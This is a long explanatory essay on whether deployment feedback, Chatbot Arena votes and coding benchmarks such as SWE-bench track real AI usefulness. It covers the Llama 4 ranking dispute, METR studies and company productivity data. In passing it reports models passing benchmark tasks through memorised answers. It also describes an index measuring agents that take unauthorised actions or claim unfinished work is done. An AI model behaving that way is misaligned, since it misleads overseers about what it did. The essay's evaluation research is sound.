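The answer depends heavily on the baseline. The table below shows three cases for two imaginary products. The large product handles a million relevant interactions a day and puts 5% of them into each group. The small product handles 200 a day and splits them equally between the groups. The baseline for complaints comes from *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which found negative feedback in about 17% of follow-up messages in a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

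| Measure | Assumed baseline | Relative change | Interactions per group | Large product | Small product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit stays | 80% | +2.28% | 7,700 | 4 hours | 77 days |
| Edit stays | 50% | +2.28% | 31,000 | 15 hours | 10 months |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | 17% | −3.13% | 80,000 | 38 hours | over 2 years |

The formula treats every interaction as independent, which makes n too small because one programmer's edits tend to resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of interactions per person and ρ is how strongly they correlate. With 20 edits per person and a correlation of 0.1, the 7,700 becomes about 22,000. The large product can still collect that many in less than half a day, but the small one needs more than seven months. Companies with many users can therefore detect small improvements that their smaller rivals practically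 cannot.

A company that tests many versions also has to allow for false positives. At the usual threshold, a version that is no better than the old one has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. If a company tests thirty such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975³⁰, or about 53%.

Fast tests don't guarantee fast progress. GitHub puts each new model for its "next edit suggestions", which resemble Cursor's Tab, through offline tests, then trials by its own engineers, and finally A/B tests on a small share of real requests. Over one summer it tried nearly thirty candidates, and none was good enough to replace the model it had released in May. The next release came in November. These are the A/B results for each release compared with the model it replaced, and the last column multiplies the first two changes to estimate how many suggestions programmers accepted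 in total:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

If GitHub measures acceptance as a share of the suggestions shown, its later releases, like Cursor's Tab update, interrupted people less without losing many useful suggestions. GitHub made the model less eager in May because developers had complained about its eagerness. Other developers wanted more suggestions, and no offline test could have settled which preference was more common.

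Longer tasks will slow these loops down. Most interactions with Composer are short, so Cursor gets feedback within an hour of the agent suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less. They think feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Cursor is currently trying to shorten its update cycle, but Cassano expects the cycle will have to lengthen again as the model takes on longer tasks. It is also harder to tell which steps of a long task helped when the user gives only one judgment at the end.

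A/B tests would slow down too. If a programmer who now reacts to 20 edits a day reacted to two finished tasks instead, collecting 7,700 reactions would take ten times as many days of use. Long tasks therefore cause the same problem for deployment feedback as for offline evaluation, and companies cannot fix it by running more copies of the test at once, because they cannot create the extra users those copies would need.

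### What usage data adds

GitHub's experience with next edit suggestions is good evidence that records of people at work contain information that public code lacks. Its developers first trained the model on pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. That model did worse than an ordinary language model, because it tended not to edit unfinished code and often did nothing. Pull requests show the final state of a change but not the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts or the moments when the code was best left alone. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, and the model trained on those was the first to beat the ordinary ones. A smaller set of high-quality sessions worked better than a larger, less carefully selected set, so GitHub needed realistic data more than a huge number of users.

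Academic studies have to rely on public conversations. Peng and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, to test whether users' ordinary replies could replace preference pairs. In their sample, 82% of follow-up messages expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer and only 1% were positive. They used a language model to sort replies by satisfaction and dropped the unclear ones, which left about 186,000 examples labelled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Their reward model learns these levels directly, so its scores are easier to compare across questions than Bradley–Terry scores.

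The researchers then used the reward model to train a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, raising its average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. Training with an existing reward model built from preference pairs raised it to 60.4, so the user conversations added about 2.2 points. The largest gains were on open-ended requests, where the score is a proxy for human taste. On MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the score rose only from 48.0 to 48.9, slightly less than with the older reward model.

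User feedback can also make models less safe. People often complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request, and a reward model trained on those complaints will learn to penalise refusals. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 such labels. The correction raised the share of test cases in which the smaller version of their reward model preferred a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%, but accuracy at preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Correcting a few hundred labels out of 186,000 changed both results substantially, and a company that watched only the average benchmark score could easily miss the effect.

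Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) also used WildChat in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta and Johns Hopkins University. They counted 26.5% of all user messages as fresh attempts with feedback, or about 36% of the messages after the first. Their figure is much higher than Peng and colleagues' because it includes people who refine a request without criticising the answer. Jin and Xu's team summarised each person's preferences from their past conversations and rewarded answers that suited that person.

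The result was mainly better personalisation. An AI judge preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones for personal fit 61.0% of the time, against 52.7% when training ignored who the user was. On AlpacaEval, a general test of following instructions, the gain was much smaller, 77.9% against 77.0%. Average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but in that experiment simulated users pointed to errors that human experts had already labelled, whereas real users often don't know where the mistake is.

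Jin and colleagues' method improved the overall win rate by 23.4 points when they filtered out poor examples, but by only 2.5 points when they used the raw conversations. Both studies found that data from many people worked better than the same amount from a few, which favours companies with many users. But both used small models and a fixed collection of old conversations, rather than a live loop like Cursor's. They show that usage data can help a model suit people better, and give much less evidence that it makes a model more capable at hard tasks.

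Cassano says Cursor started Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the next steps as more pre-training and then large-scale reinforcement learning (RL). Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, described real-time RL, or learning from live users, as the cherry on top. Cassano calls it "pretty inefficient" for now. In a simulation, the developer can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, whereas a user provides only one. A bad attempt may also lose the customer, whereas in a simulation it only wastes some computing. The model also has to be good before people will use it enough to provide feedback, so Cursor can't build a model from scratch this way.

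*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the next version, Composer 2.5, as it had before. Cursor has a lot of live feedback, so it would have less reason to invest so heavily in synthetic tasks if that feedback were already the better source of new ability.

### Changing the terms to get more data

Companies are nonetheless making an effort to collect usage data. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that the company would train on chats and coding sessions from people on its Free, Pro and Max plans if they allowed it. Existing users could put off the choice until 8 October, but then had to make it to keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal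 data usage*, points out that Anthropic had previously trained on conversations only if users switched the setting on, and now may do so unless they switch it off.

Anthropic expected the data to improve coding, analysis and reasoning, and also to make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. The same data can therefore serve both capability and safety research.

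GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) made a similar change for individual Copilot users from 24 April 2026, again with an opt-out. The data may include suggestions that people accepted or modified, the code around their cursor, how they moved between files, and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub justified the change by pointing to data from Microsoft employees, which had raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, but it did not publish the size of the increase.

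These decisions show that the companies expect usage data to be valuable, but not how valuable it is. Companies lose fairly little by asking for the data, and might collect it just to keep a rival from getting ahead. Anthropic and GitHub also left out their business customers, whose work is probably the best guide to whether a model is economically useful. Companies can still learn from whether those customers renew their contracts, but that takes months and doesn't show researchers which answer was wrong.

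## Why did Llama 4's Chatbot Arena ranking mislead?

Developers can get people's opinions of a model before it has any customers by putting it on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on its answers. In April 2025, Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that placed it second on the site, but the version people could download ranked 32nd.

Researchers from UC Berkeley and other universities started Chatbot Arena in 2023. Its operators called themselves LMArena at the time of the Llama 4 dispute and now go by Arena.

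### How votes become scores

A visitor types a question, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, to all the votes at once. On Arena's scale the formula is

P(voters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S(B) − S(A)) ÷ 400))

where S(A) and S(B) are the two models' scores. Suppose A has 1417 points and B has 1317. Then

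P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−100 ÷ 400)) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.562) ≈ 0.64

so A should win 64% of their battles. A lead of 20 points means winning only about 53%.

Arena's software calculates the scores that make people's votes as likely as possible. This is fairer than ranking models by their share of wins, because beating a strong opponent raises a score more than beating a weak one. It also allows a comparison between two models that have never been matched against each other, as long as they have opponents in common.

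A score is uncertain until many people have voted. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), a critical audit of the site, puts the standard error at about 347 ÷ √n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

Chatbot Arena lies somewhere between a benchmark and deployment. Real people ask whatever they like, so an AI developer can't prepare for a fixed list of questions, but it can collect votes before releasing a model. Unlike people using a product, voters usually have no task that depends on the answer, and they can vote for code without running it. In 2025 the site also limited questions to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 English words, which excluded long documents and large programs. Visitors tend to be software developers, and the questions reflect their interests. Singh and colleagues mention a sample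 of 33,000 conversations that contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

### The version that came second

Meta disclosed in its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, that the score of 1417 belonged to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many people assumed that Meta had released the experimental version, but soon noticed that the model they had downloaded lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

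On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement that day, quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena would update its policies. The published battles showed that the experimental version consistently gave longer and more engaging answers than the public one. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online accused Meta of cheating in the title of its article, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, but acknowledged that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put the word "experimental" in the model's name.

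LMArena then tested the public version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported on 12 April that it ranked 32nd, and Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* gives the same rank. It was behind GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. The fall in rank exaggerates the difference in quality, since the gaps between neighbouring models were often marginal, according to The Decoder.

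Neowin reported that a Meta executive denied the company had manipulated its benchmark scores. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun also said he had done almost no work on Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. But his account fits what LMArena had already shown.

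Meta released a different model from the one it had tested. That alone made the ranking useless to anyone deciding whether to download Maverick, however well the votes had measured the experimental version. The experimental version's score may also have been inflated, because Meta had tuned the model to the voters' taste and may have picked a variant that had been lucky in the voting.

### Picking the best of 27 variants

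Developers often train several variants of a model that differ in the last stages of training. LMArena let them test these anonymously and publish a score only for a model they released. To count each company's variants, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, using a program that asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and one from the start-up Reka. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for questions about images.

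The count of 27 is approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves, and a few of the 27 gave only one or two answers that pointed to Meta. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they started the study because they thought a Cohere model was getting too few battles. LMArena disputed many of their claims but not the count of 27.

Testing many variants and keeping the highest score produces a misleading number even if every vote is honest. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per variant. Some variants will score higher by luck, just as some versions that are no better pass when a company runs many A/B tests. On average, the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 20 points better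 than it is. Singh and colleagues use a simpler approximation, √(2 ln N) standard deviations for N variants, which is too high for so few variants and would give 26 points.

In practice the variants will not be equally good. If their true scores have a standard deviation of σ and the voting adds a standard error of s, then

winner's average lead = 2.0 × √(σ² + s²)

and the share of that lead which is luck is s² ÷ (σ² + s²). The table applies this to 27 variants, with all figures in Arena points.

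| True spread between variants (σ) | Standard error (s) | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 6.3 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 20 | 10 | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

When the variants really differ, picking the highest scorer gains more points, mostly because voters actually prefer that variant.

LMArena's objections centred on this distinction. Singh and colleagues had initially claimed that private testing could add about 100 points. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published by LMArena, says this figure came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation, which started from real Arena data, gave about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, accuses the researchers of confusing random error with real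 differences between variants, and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

LMArena was right that random error adds little. Singh and colleagues' own formula gives a gain of 17.7 points from picking the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, much closer to LMArena's figure of 11 than to 100. Their simulation now uses the Bradley–Terry model, and the main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary box still lists 100 points from 10. Gaining 50 points from 20 variants requires a total standard deviation of about 27 points, mostly from real differences between the variants, and nobody outside Meta knows whether its variants differed by that much.

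The researchers also ran a small experiment on the live site. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between the two copies. LMArena correctly answered that the confidence intervals overlapped. Each interval was about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and even those intervals overlapped slightly. The experiment mainly shows that a rank is a poor summary of a score when many models have similar scores.

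LMArena's other defence was that luck disappears as new people vote on the released model. But if the new votes are added to the old ones, the error from luck shrinks only in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. A model that was 13 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 8 points too high after another 2,000. New votes also could not have corrected Meta's score, because Meta never released the model that earned it.

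Luck probably explains little of the gap between the two versions of Maverick. In Cohere's experiment, 17 points covered four places and 38 points covered nine, so 20 points of luck might move a model about five places. The two versions of Maverick were 30 places apart, and people could see that they wrote differently.

### Who gets the votes

Testing on the site also gives a company data. A developer that serves its own model receives every question visitors send to it, so it collects far more questions by testing 27 variants than by testing one. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Companies whose models run on someone else's computers could ask for only 20% of the data from their battles.

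From about two million battles and leaderboard records covering 243 models, Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of sampled battles, while the highest share for a Reka model was 3.3%. These daily peaks are rough because the researchers sampled only 100 to 200 battles a day.

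LMArena disputed an earlier claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. It put the figure at 40.9% and said the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The two sides were probably counting different things, because the researchers count open-source models, which have more permissive licences, separately from open-weight ones. Their figures for the two categories, 8.8% and 29.7%, add up to 38.5%, which is close to LMArena's number. This disagreement doesn't affect the estimate that two companies received about 40% of the data.

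LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that since January it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It did not compare Cohere with Meta. LMArena had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, but the policy did not spell out that every developer could test several variants, so smaller developers could reasonably have missed this. LMArena promised to state it explicitly in future.

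LMArena said that it showed the best models in more battles to give visitors a better experience. According to its current policy, the scores remain unbiased because the calculation reweights the votes. Reweighting may well keep the ranking fair, but small developers still receive fewer questions from visitors.

Uneven sampling can also distort the ranking when visitors' questions change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score that reflects older questions. The researchers simulated four models on two kinds of task, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. When they retired one model before the switch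 between tasks, the order of all four changed. They invented these win rates, so the simulation shows that retirement can change the order of a ranking but not how much it did so on the real site.

### Tuning to voters' taste

If luck was a small problem, the important question is whether voters prefer the more useful answers. Maverick's experimental version won votes with long, lively answers. Willison notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length also tend to do well, regardless of the model's quality.

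Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena's data. They trained three copies of a fairly small Cohere model (7 billion parameters), identically except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

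| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain the researchers report as 112%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the change equals about 200 Arena points, ten times the gain from luck in the example of 27 equal variants. Developers can also benefit because visitors repeat questions. About 7% of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

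LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not show a 112% gain on the real site. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, and the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* now says that the gain was on ArenaHard. The evidence for some gain on the site is harder to dismiss, because LMArena itself published ArenaHard, and its results correlate 98.6% with the site's rankings. But that correlation comes from models that developers had not necessarily trained on Arena data, and it could be weaker for models that they had.

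The flat MMLU scores led the researchers to suspect overfitting, meaning that the model had learned the peculiarities of one test instead of becoming generally better. Their experiment can't establish this, because a model could become much better at answering people's questions without learning new facts, and its MMLU score would hardly change. To tell whether people's preferences reflected usefulness or only taste, someone would have to check whether the preferred answers were correct or helped people finish a task.

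Some indirect evidence suggested that the models Chatbot Arena voters preferred were not always the most useful. Willison's preferred model for everyday work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranked 20th on the site at the end of April 2025. That month it was the most heavily used model on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between companies' models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy considered Claude 3.5 one of the strongest models for everyday use, although it ranked much lower on Chatbot Arena. According to The Decoder, he also saw small models with "little to no real-world knowledge" near the top.

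Karpathy suggested ranking models by their use on OpenRouter instead, because its customers have real work to do and an incentive to choose well. That would replace votes with deployment feedback, but Willison points out that one very large customer could change the ranking by switching models. The ranking would also depend on price and the mix of customers, and people building software may need different things from people who chat.

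### How Arena has changed

Arena's firmest rules address developers releasing a different model from the one tested. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score to appear at an early launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The developer must also make the model publicly available within two weeks. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. These requirements were already in the 30 April 2026 version of the policy.

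Arena has reduced the effect of luck but still allows private testing. A model that collected its votes anonymously now has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena also publishes a range of plausible ranks beside each model's exact rank, which would have shown that the gap between Cohere's two identical copies was unimportant. In February 2026 Arena released the code that calculates its rankings. But its policy includes neither the strict limit on private variants nor the permanent public record of every score that Singh and colleagues had asked for. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the variants, so a reader can't tell whether a score was the best of two attempts or of 27.

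Leading companies still use the site. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that GPT-6 Astra joined the coding leaderboard on 5 September 2026, the agent leaderboard on 8 September and the text leaderboard on 11 September. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 joined the text leaderboard on 13 September. Besides publicity, developers that test unreleased models receive conversation data, which Arena's policy says is meant to help them improve their models. Since September 2025, LMArena has also sold evaluations to AI companies, so it now earns money from some of the developers it ranks.

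Arena has tried to measure more than taste, and its *Product Changelog* lists a ranking by factual accuracy introduced in July 2026. Later that month Arena added AutoEvals, which replace voters with reward models trained on millions of past votes, so the models reproduce whatever taste the voters had.

The biggest change is Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026. Visitors give an AI agent a real task, and Arena tracks how the visitors respond, such as whether they download the files it produces, express disapproval or make it try again. This is similar to how Cursor learns from its customers, and it brings the site closer to deployment. In October Arena used the same sessions to build an Alignment Index, which measures how often agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or claim to have finished work that they haven't. Capability and safety researchers can therefore get feedback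 from the same conversations.

Arena has already had to fix some of these measures. Its score for steerability, or how well a model responds to correction, originally counted only whether the model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that was right the first time got no credit. Arena changed the calculation on 30 September. Less than two weeks later, it replaced a similar score for agents' use of the command line because the old score ignored every session in which nothing went wrong.

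## Do higher benchmark scores mean more useful work?

Most capability research still relies on tests that a computer can score. Software is the best field for checking whether those scores track usefulness, because automatic tests can score code within minutes and programmers leave records of whether a colleague accepted the code, whether anyone released it and how many people downloaded the result.

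### Would a project accept the code?

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from problems that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix solves the problem and whether everything that worked before still works. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that it chose after engineers had checked 1,699. AI developers then routinely reported scores on it when they released a new model.

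A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the official version, want more from a fix than passing tests. In a study reported in March, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to judge 296 AI-written fixes. The fixes covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models, the newest released in September 2025. The maintainers also judged 47 fixes by human programmers, all of which the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who wrote each fix, though they may sometimes have guessed.

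The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though their own projects had already merged them. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so a model would get 34 ÷ 68 = 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its fixes. On this scale, models scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, about half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

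METR also converted both sets of verdicts into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Fixes that passed the tests | Horizon according to tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

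These horizons are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, and METR is confident only that the tests overstate them by a large amount. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes are more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing fixes failed to solve the problem. Maintainers accepted Opus 4's fixes hardly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, though more of the rejected ones worked but were badly written. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 did about as well as Opus 4 on the tests, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

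It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainer scores is growing. Maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, the gap narrowed.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models because each had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the complaints about style, and does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. But the maintainers also did not mark fixes down for lacking new tests, which a real project would often require.

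### Flawed tests and remembered answers

Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the task description left out. In one task, the tests looked for a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another, the description covered one problem, but the tests checked for fixes to three.

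The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit are all sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. If the 82 tasks are impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge can score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so there was little room left to measure improvement.

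OpenAI's result seems to conflict with METR's. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. To check this, it showed them 31 such fixes for 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected an acceptable fix. The samples probably explain much of the difference, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are a likely cause. A fix can also work without being good enough to merge. But METR's sample was small and not random, so the true gap between the tests' and maintainers' acceptance rates could be somewhat smaller than 24 points.

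SWE-bench has the opposite problem too, because its tasks come from public code that AI companies use for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly mention. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned in training when Django, the software project in question, added this parameter.

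OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given little more than a task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

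OpenAI later retracted this recommendation. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. If so, a model that scores 80% must have passed some broken tasks, and these account for at least 10 points of its score. It could have passed them by guessing or remembering what the tests required, or because the tests were too weak to detect an incomplete fix.

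A benchmark score can therefore be too low because of strict tests, or too high because of weak tests or memorized answers. These errors don't reliably cancel out. They can also distort comparisons between models, since one model may have memorized more answers than another. Although three engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI took 18 months to announce that it should no longer be used to measure the best models.

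### Timing programmers with and without AI

Even perfect tests would not show whether programmers finish sooner when they use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that measured this. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

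Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models of early 2025 could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so a model's score was a poor guide to its effect on people who already knew their code well. The trial tested tools that are now long out of date, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to distrust informal polls like the one among Anthropic's staff.

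METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero effect, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

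A trial can understate the time AI saves if programmers leave out tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't affect the other six. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the programmer keeps two of those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of 2 × 0.5 ÷ 8 = 12.5% on the remaining eight.

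Timing had also become harder, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, fixed tasks that everyone attempts, and trials that assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This last design would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would give the most enthusiastic AI users even more reason to refuse. METR also plans to rely more on records of ordinary work, where nobody has to give up AI.

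### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses such records from a medium-sized software company, covering 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them merged. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

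Many things changed at the company over that time, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is a 46% gain at the April 2026 level of use. The size is uncertain, since the average gain after adoption ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method.

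The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total, so the developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. But the researchers could not measure what the extra code was worth. Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

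Reviewers could not keep up, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. Merged pull requests in 2026 had therefore received less human scrutiny than those in 2024, so counting them is a weaker measure of good work. The company did not undo changes more often, so quality probably didn't collapse, but He and colleagues warn that how often changes are undone would not reveal slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

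The gains also varied with the age of the code. After adopting AI, developers produced about 44% more in code repositories (project folders) created since 2022. In older ones they produced only 12% more, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down on mature projects. A benchmark made of small, self-contained tasks may therefore predict usefulness better for new code than for old.

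### From written code to downloaded software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because people in the same year might be using AI without leaving a public sign. Adopting autocomplete and then two kinds of coding agent raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

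Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by supposing that every stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort, and that one is a poor substitute for the other. In its simplest form, their model says that if the previous stage's output grows by a factor of X and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

Y = (θ × X^(−r) + 1 − θ)^(−1 ÷ r), where r = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

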